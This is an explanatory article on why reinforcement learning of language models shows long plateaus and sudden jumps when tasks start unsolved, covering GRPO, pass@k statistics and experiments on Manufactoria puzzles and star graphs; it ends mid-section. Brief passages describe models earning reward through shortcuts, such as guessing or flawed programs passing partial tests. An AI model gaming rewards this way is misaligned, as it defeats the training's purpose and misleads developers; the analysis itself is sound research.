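# Long plateaus and sudden jumps when reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks they never solve at first

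## Reinforcement learning from zero success: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, each try receives a score, called the reward, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring tries more likely. AI developers use it heavily to improve large language models at mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers without human help. Some language models have failed a task in every sampled attempt and then, after enough training, solved it. Their reward stays near zero for a long time, sometimes hundreds of training steps, and then climbs abruptly to near-perfect. This is surprising because the method learns from success, so one would expect a model to learn nothing from a task it never solves.

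In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on a family of programming puzzles called Manufactoria, which it had failed at 128 attempts per problem. After a warm-up with partial credit, the model spent about 450 steps with fewer than 1% of its programs fully working, then ended up solving essentially all of the puzzles. Such a jump may mean that training gave the model a new procedure, or that it slowly multiplied correct attempts that the model was already producing too rarely for anyone to see. Telling these apart requires understanding how the update works when no attempt succeeds, and how little a measured success rate of zero proves.

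### How a group of attempts becomes an update

The base model is the language model before the reinforcement learning under study, even if its developer has already fine-tuned it in other ways. At each training step, the training program takes a batch of problems and samples several attempts at each one. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem in one step form a group. Sun and colleagues use 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 768 rollouts per step.

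An automatic checker gives every rollout a reward. For a math problem, it may compare the final answer with a stored one, and for a programming problem, it runs the program on test cases. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For programs, this is called the full-pass reward, and it is 1 only if the program passes every test. A per-test reward instead gives partial credit, equal to the fraction of tests the program passes.

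Most of the experiments on plateaus and jumps turn these rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and judges each rollout against the others in its group. If the $G$ rollouts of a group earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

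$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The same advantage applies to every token (every small chunk of text) in the rollout. A positive value pushes the probability of those tokens up, and a negative value pushes it down.

If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}/16$, about 0.242. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, roughly +3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.0625/0.242, roughly −0.26. The sixteen advantages sum to zero, so the success's advantage is fifteen times as large in magnitude as each failure's.

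Now take a group in which all 16 fail. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which leaves every numerator at 0. No rollout is better than its group, and the reward gives the update no direction at all. (The formula strictly reads 0/0 here; software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, and the advantages come out as zero.)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a compact version of this. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the GRPO update for that problem equals

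$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the correct rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the incorrect ones. The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the group succeeds. With one success in sixteen it is still 0.242, about half the maximum, but it is 0 when every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds.

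Bay and Yearick call a group silent if its rollouts all succeed or all fail. A group of $G$ rollouts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where the success probability $p$ is the chance that a single rollout solves the problem. At one success per thousand rollouts, more than 98% of groups of 16 are silent. Silent groups are also common in ordinary training. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44% for groups of eight.

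Two popular variants of GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, still learn nothing from a problem when every attempt in its group fails. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples replacements, which requires additional rollouts. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the factor in front of the update is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. For one success in sixteen, the factor falls from 0.242 to 0.059, so a rare success has less effect. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO improved on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

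When every attempt at a problem fails, "no gradient" means only that the reward term contributes nothing for that problem in that step. All problems share the same weights, so a success on an easier problem in the batch can change how the model handles the hard one. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and some training software adds an entropy term, which rewards varied output. Both can take effect without a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model using only the entropy term, and its score on MATH500, a standard test set, rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. A model can therefore change without any successes, but a group of failed attempts provides no information about which changes would bring it closer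 to a solution.

A rollout can also succeed without the behaviour that the training is supposed to teach. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses earns the reward half the time, and the update reinforces the guess. From here on, a "successful group" therefore means one in which at least one rollout succeeds through the intended behaviour.

### What zero successes in 128 attempts establish

Researchers usually state the starting point of these experiments in terms of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts solves the problem. For a single problem with success probability $p$,

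$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred rollouts has a pass@128 of 72%. If it solves the problem once in a thousand rollouts, its pass@128 is 12%. The figure reported for a set of problems is the average over the set.

Nobody observes $p$ directly, so pass@k has to come from counting. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give the standard estimator, which they credit to work by Chen and colleagues from 2021. Sample $n$ rollouts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

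$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible subsets of $k$ rollouts that contain a correct one. With one success in 128 rollouts, the estimate of pass@16 is 12.5%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. But if all 128 rollouts fail, it returns exactly 0 for every $k$ up to 128, whatever the true $p$ is. Walder and Karkhanis also show that no unbiased estimator exists when $n$ is smaller than $k$, so 128 rollouts cannot give an unbiased estimate of pass@1000.

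"Pass@128 = 0" thus describes only what happened in a sample. Sun and colleagues define "pass@K=0" in the same way, as failure even after many sampled attempts. "Zero initial success" is a convenient name for this result, as long as the number of samples is given with it.

The chance of $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest success probability that the sample does not rule out at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this exact limit, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, for the same problem in medicine, where a side effect never shows up in a trial. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is about $3/n$ once $n$ exceeds about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" but warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a drug is free of the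 effect.

For one problem and 128 rollouts, the limit is 2.3%, or about one success in 43. At that rate, nearly a third of all groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success, so GRPO would have a learning signal from the first few steps. So 128 failures on a single problem may just be the result of moderate difficulty and bad luck.

A hundred problems with 128 rollouts each provide much stronger evidence. If all 12,800 rollouts fail, the upper limit on the average success probability is 3/12,800, or about one in 4,300. The result would be equally compatible with 99 problems at exactly zero and one at 2.3%, which has the same average. Such a lopsided mixture is less plausible if the problems all come from one template and differ only in detail, so the limit then gives some information about each problem. For a mixed collection of competition problems, it is little guide to any particular one.

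Even a model that succeeds only once in 4,300 attempts can still learn quite a lot. At that rate, training with 768 rollouts per step produces one success every five or six steps on average, or about 80 over 450 steps, even if the model doesn't improve. The table shows what to expect from an evaluation and from a training run at several possible success probabilities.

| Success probability | Chance of no success in 128 rollouts | Chance of no success in 12,800 rollouts | Average successes in training at 768 rollouts per step |
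|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28% | practically none | about 8 per step |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | about 3 in a million | about 3 every 4 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.7% | 28% | 1 every 13 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 98.7% | 1 every 1,300 steps |

The last two rows are harder to interpret. An evaluation with 12,800 rollouts is much smaller than the training run, which draws more than that in its first seventeen steps. Training can therefore find successes that the evaluation had little chance of finding. At a success rate of one in a million, however, a run of a few hundred steps would most likely end without a single success unless something other than luck raised the odds.

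The limit also assumes independent rollouts under fixed conditions. Changing the prompt, raising the sampling temperature (which makes the choice of tokens more random) or allowing longer answers can change $p$, so the limit applies only to the settings that were tested. A model can also score zero because its answers are in the wrong format, since a checker that cannot find an answer gives no reward for it. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of some reinforcement-learning gains to fixing such format errors.

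### Plateau, jump and the word "grokking"

A plateau is a long stretch of training in which measured success stays near zero. A jump is a rise from near-zero to high success that takes little training compared with the plateau before it. Both terms describe the shape of the success curve and imply no particular cause.

With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate below 1% can mean anything from zero to seven successes in each step. On a plot whose vertical axis runs to 100%, a rise from 0.005% to 0.5% looks flat, though it is a hundredfold improvement. Equations for how success makes further success more likely under GRPO predict this kind of hidden growth, because rarer successes also mean rarer updates. A flat curve therefore does not by itself show whether the model is learning.

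Several authors call these jumps "grokking". The word comes from *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied something rather different. They trained a small neural network, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in the tables of arithmetic-like operations. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network trained on half of all the equations, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and was tested on the other half. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the test half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and became close to perfect only near a million. For a long time, the network had in effect memorised its examples without finding the rule behind them.

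In original grokking, training accuracy rises early and test accuracy rises late, whereas in the reinforcement-learning case the training reward itself rises late. A model on a Manufactoria plateau fails on the very problems it is training on. Power and colleagues gave their network the right answer to every training equation, so each error produced a useful correction from the first step. GRPO provides no right answers, so useful corrections can't begin until the model samples one. There is no reason to expect that the explanation for why a grokking network leaves a solution that already fits its training data perfectly will also explain how a model on a reward plateau finds its first solution.

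Sun and colleagues correctly describe the original meaning of grokking before claiming to be the first to show it in the reinforcement learning of large language models. The two uses of the word share the shape of the curve, a long flat stretch followed by an abrupt rise. That is a fair reason to borrow the word, but it doesn't show that the older explanations apply here.

Wang and colleagues report a result closer to the original grokking pattern, but they don't call it grokking. They trained a small model on a single mathematics problem. It mastered that problem within 100 steps, yet its average score on six test sets rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. They distinguish this from grokking because grokking depends heavily on regularisation such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, and weight decay made almost no difference in their runs (71.4%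 on MATH500 with it, 71.8% without). This argument is not decisive, because Power and colleagues produced the division curve without weight decay, though they did find that it helped a great deal, more than halving the data needed compared with most other interventions.

"Phase transition" is the other borrowed term, and it can imply a much stronger claim. In physics, a first-order phase transition involves two states that can exist under the same conditions, separated by an energy barrier. For example, very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance makes it freeze. The system's state then depends on its history (hysteresis), and the time to cross the barrier depends exponentially on the barrier's height and the amount of noise.

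Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) make the claim in this strong sense and test it in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They built very simple networks whose barriers they could calculate, and deliberately started some of them in the wrong state. A network converged in about 10 passes through the data from a random start, but the same network took about 5,500 passes from the wrong state, followed by a sudden escape. The waiting time varied with the noise in training much as the physical law predicts. Researchers still dispute whether this happens in ordinary grokking. Some have proposed a different kind of barrier, while others found none and suggested a slow relaxation like that of glass. Ersoy and Wiesner suspect that "grokking" may cover several distinct mechanisms that only look alike.

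Sun and colleagues use "phase transition" to mean "a sudden leap from failure to mastery", where sudden means abrupt on the scale of the run. They do not claim that the model was in a stable state and had to overcome a barrier to leave it, and they do not measure a barrier or test for hysteresis. Their evidence does not require either one, because steady growth from a very low starting point could produce a curve of the same shape.

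### Two readings of a jump

Amplification means that training raises the probability of correct solutions that the base model already samples, however rarely. On this reading, the base model might solve the task in one rollout in ten thousand, and each success makes the next slightly more likely. The success rate rises gradually during the plateau, and the jump appears when it becomes high enough to see on the plot.

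A new procedure is a way of solving the task that the base model uses too rarely, if at all, for a feasible number of samples to reveal. On this reading, training did more during the plateau than make an existing solution more frequent. The model combined steps it had never combined before, or began using an approach that sampling the base model would not have found.

The qualification about plausible detection is necessary because a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. Every finite text, including every correct program, therefore has some chance of appearing, and without a cut-off all learning would count as amplification. But the cut-off depends on how many rollouts one is willing to sample, so some cases are ambiguous. Suppose that a problem requires ten dependent steps (its horizon is ten) and that the base model gets each one right a quarter of the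 time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million rollouts. Someone who samples a thousand rollouts will probably find no solution and conclude that the model lacks the procedure, while someone who samples ten million will probably find several and call the later jump amplification.

The dispute predates the Manufactoria result. According to Sun and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that base models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions once $k$ in pass@k is large enough, so the training only sharpens abilities the base model already had. Wu and colleagues added a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues reported the opposite for certain letter puzzles, on which the base model did badly and prolonged training extended what it could solve. Sun and colleagues think both happen, depending on the reward, the data and the task's difficulty.

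A correct rollout from the base model is direct evidence for amplification if it uses the same method that the trained model later uses. A lucky guess or a different route to the answer leaves the question open. No single observation is equally direct evidence for a new procedure. More failures from the base model only lower the upper limit on $p$, which is 3/$n$ after $n$ failed attempts and never reaches zero.

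## Experiments that give partial credit first

When every program in a group fails, the full-pass reward gives GRPO no signal to learn from. One remedy is to give partial credit for each test passed. A program that passes six tests out of ten then scores higher than one that passes two, so GRPO can update the model before any program passes them all. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) obtained the Manufactoria jump this way in *DELTA-Code*, an earlier version of *RL Grokking Recipe*.

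### The Manufactoria puzzles

Manufactoria is a Flash game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, which is a row of red and blue squares, plus yellow and green ones in the harder puzzles. The factory must either send the robot to the exit or reject it, depending on the tape. Some puzzles also require the factory to change the tape.

Sun and colleagues rewrote the game's two-dimensional layouts as a small text language, which they explain to the model in the prompt. Besides a start and an end, the language has only two kinds of node, pullers and painters. A puller handles two colours. If the front square of the tape is one of them, the puller removes the square and sends the robot along the branch for that colour. If the front square is neither colour, or the tape is empty, the robot takes a branch labelled EMPTY. A painter adds a square of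 a fixed colour to the back of the tape. The factory rejects any robot that takes a branch the program does not list or loops forever.

In the puzzle family called HAS, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given run of colours. This program accepts red-and-blue tapes that contain blue, red, red, red (BRRR):

```
START start:
  NEXT s0

PULLER_RB s0:
  [R] s0
  [B] s1

PULLER_RB s1:
  [R] s2
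  [B] s1

PULLER_RB s2:
  [R] s3
  [B] s1

PULLER_RB s3:
  [R] end
  [B] s1

END end
```

The robot's position among the four pullers shows how much of the pattern it has just read. On the tape BBRRR, s0 removes the first B and sends the robot to s1. The second B keeps it at s1, because that B could also be the start of the pattern. Three reds then take the robot through s2 and s3 to the exit. On a tape without the pattern, the tape empties before the robot reaches the exit, so the robot takes the unlisted EMPTY branch and fails.

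This is the core of a program that the model wrote after training, without the extra pullers it used to skip yellow and green squares. Before training, the model wrote a similar chain of states for the same puzzle, but that program rejected the robot at the first square that did not fit. The earlier program therefore finds BRRR only at the start of a tape. It rejects BBRRR, although the model's explanation listed that tape as accepted.

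Sun and colleagues give three reasons to think these puzzles were absent from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. Players' solutions exist only as images on old websites, and the text language is new. The puzzles are also new, not copies of the game's levels. They also argue that, with only two limited node types, solving the puzzles requires strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

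The new language and the new puzzles make it very unlikely that the model had memorised answers. The argument about strategy is less convincing for HAS, because searching for a pattern with a finite-state machine (a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them) is textbook computer science. The base model's failed answer even proposed a finite-state machine by name, but its rule for where to go after a mismatch was wrong.

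### Three ways of rewarding the same model

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, with 742 HAS puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Sun and colleagues sorted the 14 Manufactoria families into four tiers of difficulty, based on the average results of four well-known models. HAS was in the second-easiest tier, but the base model's full-pass rate was still 0% at pass@128. If that figure covers all 100 test puzzles, the earlier calculation for 12,800 failures applies, and the average success probability was probably below one in 4,300.

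Sun and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from a reference model to zero, so when all 768 programs in a step failed (16 for each of 48 puzzles), GRPO got no signal for updating the weights.

Training stalled with the full-pass reward alone. The model improved at first with only the per-test reward, but the improvement levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test.

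Sun and colleagues then trained a model with the per-test reward as a warm-up before switching it to the full-pass reward. The full-pass rate plateaued for about 450 steps, then jumped to 100%.

The plateau took a lot of computing time, and someone who stopped the run at step 400 would have recorded a failure. Sun and colleagues report that 1,000 steps take about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so 450 steps would take about 32 hours. In that time, the model would go through the training puzzles about 29 times and make roughly 465 attempts at each one.

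### Why partial credit starts the learning but does not finish it

In an invented group of 16 programs, twelve pass 90% of the tests and four pass 50%. None is fully correct, so the full-pass reward gives every program an advantage of zero. With the per-test reward, the better twelve get an advantage of +0.58 each and the worse four get −1.73. Training therefore pushes the model toward programs that pass more tests, even though it has never solved the puzzle.

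Now suppose that one of the twelve better programs passes every test. The two rewards then give very different advantages:

| Programs in the group | Tests passed | Advantage with per-test reward | Advantage with full-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +1.09 | +3.87 |
| 11 | 90% | +0.53 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 50% | −1.72 | −0.26 |

The per-test reward favours the correct program, but it also reinforces the eleven near misses, whose combined advantage is more than five times as large. If the near misses share a flaw, training makes that flaw more common. The full-pass reward reinforces only the correct program and makes the near misses less likely.

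Partial credit can also stop providing a training signal. If all 16 programs share a flaw and pass the same 90% of the tests, their rewards are equal, and the model learns no more from them than if they had all failed. Flawed programs that score well are easy to imagine in HAS. A factory that rejects every robot passes every test whose right answer is "reject", and one that looks for the pattern only at the start of the tape also passes some of the others. This would explain why per-test training levelled off, although Sun and colleagues do not examine which flawed programs the model had settled on.

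The switch to full-pass reward can only work if the warmed-up model sometimes writes a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues put its rate of correct programs below 0.01% in one passage and below 1% in another. Both statements can be true, but the limits differ by a factor of 100, and the plateau is much easier to explain if the true rate was near 1%.

The warm-up also affects what the experiment shows about learning from zero success. The model solved no HAS puzzles in the initial evaluation, but during the warm-up it earned more credit for failed programs that were closer to working. This gave it far more information than a pass-or-fail reward would, and many tasks have no tests that can provide such partial credit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in mathematics, where grading the intermediate steps takes a lot of resources. They hope rubrics, step-by-step checkers and simulations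 can provide similar feedback in mathematics and science, but they did not try this.

### Attempts to shorten the plateau

Sun and colleagues blamed the long plateau on the scarcity of successes, so they tried to get more out of each one. They first used experience replay, storing the solution whenever the model solved a training puzzle. When the same puzzle came up again, they added up to three of its most recent stored solutions to the new rollouts, so the group could contain a success even if every new rollout failed. With 742 puzzles and 48 per step, each puzzle came up about every 15 steps, so one lucky solution could contribute to many later updates.

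The jump came earlier with replay, but the climb after it was slower than in ordinary training. Sun and colleagues think this is because the stored solutions came from older versions of the model. GRPO works best on text that the current model is likely to produce, and an old solution may no longer be likely. Replay can shorten a plateau with rare successes, but it can't help a run that has none, because there is nothing to store until the model has solved a puzzle at least once.

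Sun and colleagues then added feedback from the tests on top of replay. When the model finished a program, they replaced the marker that ends its answer with information such as the tests it had failed, and let it continue writing. One round of feedback made the jump come earlier but made training less stable. After the feedback, the model often repeated its original wrong solution. They suspect that the instability came from the inserted text, which the model had not written. Because they tested feedback only together with replay, the effect of feedback alone is unclear.

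### A family that the warm-up did not unlock

The same warm-up failed on PREPEND, a family from the second-hardest tier. In a typical puzzle, the factory must put BR at the beginning of the tape. The score for passing individual tests rose a little and soon levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warm-up's success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the family.

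The rules of the language suggest a more specific reason. Painters can add squares only at the back of the tape, so the factory cannot put BR directly at the front. One solution is to paint a yellow marker at the back, followed by B and R. The factory then moves the original squares one at a time from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front, and removes the marker. This leaves BR followed by the original tape.

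A program that implements only half of this method earns almost no reward. For example, a factory that paints the marker but never moves the squares gets every tape wrong. A factory that only adds BR at the back gives the right answer for an empty tape and for tapes that repeat BR, such as BRBR. A per-test reward would therefore favour this dead end over an unfinished version of the real solution. Partial credit helps only when programs that score better are also closer to a full solution, and counting passed tests does not guarantee this.

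The PREPEND result does not prove that the model could never learn the task. The HAS run also looked like a failure for hundreds of steps, and a different warm-up or a larger model might have succeeded on PREPEND. Sun and colleagues also found that, in HAS, prior training on a related puzzle family could replace the partial credit, but training on a less related family could not.

### Jumps with other models and tasks

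Sun and colleagues report three more jumps. In one, they trained a different model, Nemotron-14B (about 14 billion parameters), on the same HAS task, and it also went through a plateau and a jump. This is the closest thing to a replication in the paper. It makes the result less likely to depend on some peculiarity of the Qwen model, though they do not report how often Nemotron-14B solved HAS puzzles before training.

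The other two jumps occurred on tasks where the base model already had some success. One was REGEX, a Manufactoria family in which the factory must recognise tapes that match a more flexible pattern, such as one or more repetitions of RBR with an optional B at the end. The Qwen model's success rate started small but not zero and rose sharply after a plateau, but performance collapsed when training continued past the peak. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping early or finding ways to stabilise training.

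On REGEX, the model improved even without the warm-up, but slowly and with occasional setbacks. After a warm-up of 100 steps of per-test reward, the same model learned faster and more steadily under the full-pass reward. So the warm-up seems to help when successes are rare, not only when the base model has no measured success.

The last jump came from BouncingSim, a set of programming tasks based on a popular informal test of coding models. The model must write a function that predicts where a ball will be at a given time as it bounces inside a polygon. The balls are also polygons, and the walls or the ball may rotate. Some scenes add gravity, moving walls or several balls. The checker compares the predicted positions with those from the physics engine Box2D. Sun and colleagues describe success as an exact match on every test, but their appendix mentions a default tolerance of 50 pixels,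 which might let a rougher simulation pass.

They trained the Qwen model on 6,000 of the easiest scenes, 1,000 from each of six families, using only the full-pass reward. They skipped the warm-up because the model could already solve some of the scenes. Its success rate still stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200 of 300. A plateau and jump can therefore occur without partial credit, even when the model can solve some tasks at the start. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) later offered a mathematical explanation for plateaus under this kind of all-or-nothing reward.

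The BouncingSim run also involved much less repetition than the HAS run. By step 200, it had used 9,600 puzzle slots for 6,000 training problems, or fewer than two visits to each on average. With so few visits, the model could hardly have gone from near zero to 70% by learning each scene separately. It must have learned something that worked across many scenes, such as a better way to handle collisions, so that success on one problem helped with others.

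### How much rests on single runs

Sun and colleagues set the random seed, which determines the random choices in a run, to 1 in their published settings. They show one training curve per setting and do not report repeating the training with other seeds. Their scores are averages over four evaluation runs, so they do not show whether scores would have jumped in a second training run.

Even a difference as large as 0% versus 100% on HAS could be luck, because rare successes can make training all-or-nothing. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle in which the right action was rare, and each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. If HAS behaves similarly, the two-phase recipe might work on nearly every seed or on only some of them. The length of the 450-step plateau and the time that replay and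 feedback appeared to save could also vary a great deal across seeds.

The range of tasks is also narrow. Sun and colleagues report using the warm-up to try to escape a full-pass rate of zero on two task families, and it worked on HAS but failed on PREPEND. Jumps also occurred on REGEX and BouncingSim, but the base models' full-pass rates on those tasks started above zero, so these results can't show that the recipe works from zero.

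Sun and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and their code is public, but nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the HAS experiment. Ten runs of 1,000 steps each, with different seeds, would take about a month on the same 16 processors at the reported speed. They would show how often the jump happens and how much its timing varies, which can't be learned from a single curve.

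## Experiments that add easier problems or partial solutions

For tasks without partial credit, a developer can keep the pass-or-fail reward and change the training problems, either by mixing in easier ones or by giving the model the first part of a solution to finish. With both methods, models have begun to learn problems that they failed in every initial sample. But adding easier problems has sometimes failed to help or done harm, and those cases show which easier problems are worth adding.

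### Path-finding without a single reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a search task that requires almost no outside knowledge. The model receives the connections of a star-shaped graph, with several branches spreading from a central node, and must name the path from the centre to the tip of one branch.

In their sample prompt, the centre is node 97 and the destination is node 252. The branches are 97–124–199, 97–285–182 and 97–81–252, but the model sees only a scrambled list of six connections. The correct answer is 97, 81, 252. None of the three connections at node 97 shows which branch leads to 252, so a model that starts there has to follow a branch to its tip, go back if the tip is wrong, and try the next branch. (Tracing the path backwards from 252 would avoid the choice, because each node on the way offers only one way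 forward.)

This graph is Degree-3-Path-3, meaning that the centre has three branches and each path has three nodes, counting the centre. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has 90 connections, and the answer is a list of ten nodes. Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the hard version with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The model never earned a reward during the run, which was capped at 1,000 steps or 24 hours.

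The complete lack of reward suggests that the model could not reliably follow a ten-node path through 90 scrambled connections. The number of branches alone can't explain it, because a model that followed branches perfectly but picked one at random would succeed one time in ten. With five rollouts per problem, as in this experiment, about 41% of groups would then contain a success.

Three more elaborate methods failed too. VinePPO and Progress Rewards grade the separate steps of an answer, and Prakash and Buvanesh ran both for about five times as long as Dr. GRPO. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of $N$ answers right, which is meant to encourage more varied attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh used $N = 8$, for which the method's formula gives failed answers a weight between 7 and 8 at any failure rate, though they clipped it to 3. When every answer fails,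 the update therefore makes those answers less likely without favoring any particular alternative. In a follow-up test on smaller graphs, the model's answers degenerated into repeated characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

All four methods solved Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, where the base model's initial success rate was about 20%. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs.

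### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to plain Dr. GRPO and changed only the data. They made half of the training set Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, which have five branches of five nodes. The model gradually learned to solve the hard graphs as well, and reached about 85% on them.

A model trained only on the smaller Degree-5-Path-5 graphs still solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the skill came from the smaller graphs. In the mixed run, GRPO probably did not depend on a lucky success on a hard graph, because practice on the smaller graphs was already making success on the hard ones common.

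Two other mixtures failed. In both, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, the reward a model would earn by solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones.

One experiment used Degree-5-Path-2 graphs, where the destination is a direct neighbour of the centre. The correct answer is the source followed by the destination, both of which are in the prompt, so the model could earn full reward on these graphs without searching. Its reasoning on harder graphs showed no sign of backtracking.

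The other used Degree-2-Path-5 graphs, which do require following a branch but have only two to check. The model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer. This works on a graph with two branches, but on a graph with ten it misses the right branch 80% of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the failure to this habit, but it can hardly be the whole reason, since a 20% success rate would have given GRPO plenty of correct answers to learn from. The model presumably also made mistakes following the longer branches.

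When the training set contained all four sizes in equal parts, the model learned every size and the reward reached 1.0, so the two unhelpful sizes did no lasting damage. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including every available difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which one will help. But their advice rests on one small model and one task, and experiments with mathematics problems show that it can backfire.

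### An equally hard puzzle that did not help

Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison in Manufactoria, the robot-sorting puzzles, to see whether easier puzzle families could replace the partial-credit warm-up for HAS.

The model first trained on 350 puzzles from three basic families, with tasks such as accepting every tape that starts with BR. Sun and colleagues then tried two alternative second stages before moving on to HAS. One used 560 puzzles from REGEX, the family with flexible patterns. The other used 535 COMPR puzzles, in which the factory reads the tape as a binary number, with blue as 1 and red as 0, and accepts it if the number is at least a threshold such as 27.

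After the REGEX stage, the model eventually solved nearly all HAS puzzles, but after the COMPR stage its pass rate on them stayed low. REGEX and COMPR had similar difficulty ratings, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the kind of task, since REGEX and HAS both involve detecting patterns while COMPR involves numerical values.

The programs support this explanation. A REGEX factory has to track how much of a pattern it has read and send the robot back to an earlier state when the pattern repeats. A HAS factory also has to track this, but it sends the robot back after a mismatch. A COMPR factory has to track how the number so far compares with a threshold, which doesn't help find BRRR in the middle of a tape.

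These results call for caution because the difficulty ratings came from other models, so COMPR may have been harder for this model. Each curriculum also seems to have been run only once.

Still, the results on star graphs and Manufactoria puzzles both suggest that an easier problem helps if solving it requires the procedure that the hard problem needs. Degree-5-Path-5 graphs require the model to follow branches, backtrack and keep trying. A model can solve the two unhelpful sizes without doing all of this, and reinforcement learning rewards the shortcut as much as the full search. A developer therefore has to know the procedure in advance to choose good practice problems.

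### Why some dense rewards vanish

A dense reward gives credit for partial progress, whereas a pass-or-fail reward depends only on the final result. Dense rewards helped the model start learning on HAS but did not help on star graphs. The findings differ because the partial credit came from different sources.

VinePPO splits an answer into steps and grades each step by sampling. From the point just before a step, the current model finishes the answer several times, and it does the same from the point just after. The advantage of the step is

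$$\hat{A}_{\text{step}} = V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

where each $V$ is the share of those continuations that end in a correct answer. Prakash and Buvanesh used three continuations per point. If one of three succeeds before the step and two of three succeed after it, the step earns +1/3. If the model never reaches a correct answer from anywhere, both values are 0 and so is every grade. The reward is dense in name, but all of it derives from final successes.

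The per-test reward in Manufactoria requires no successes at all, because it comes from running the faulty program itself.

A comparable reward for star graphs might count how many connections in the model's answer exist in the graph. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test such a reward, so their results are no evidence against partial credit from an outside checker. This reward might also leave the model stuck, as the per-test reward did in the PREPEND family, because a path made of real connections would earn the full reward even if it followed the wrong branch.

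Progress Rewards can grade steps even when the model being trained never succeeds, because a different model, called the prover, finishes the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could already solve hard graphs, the model trained on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs alone and the one trained on the successful mixture. About 50% of steps received a non-zero grade with the weaker prover and about 60% with the stronger. The model being trained still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

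They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model in training. A step from which a skilled prover can finish may be useless to a model that cannot follow a branch. Non-zero grades are therefore not enough, because the model must also be able to build on the attempts that get better grades. This matters little in practice, since anyone who has such a prover has already solved the task.

### Starting from part of a solution

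Competition math problems rarely come with smaller versions. Two methods from 2026 make a hard problem easier by giving the model the beginning of a solution and rewarding it if it reaches the correct answer from there.

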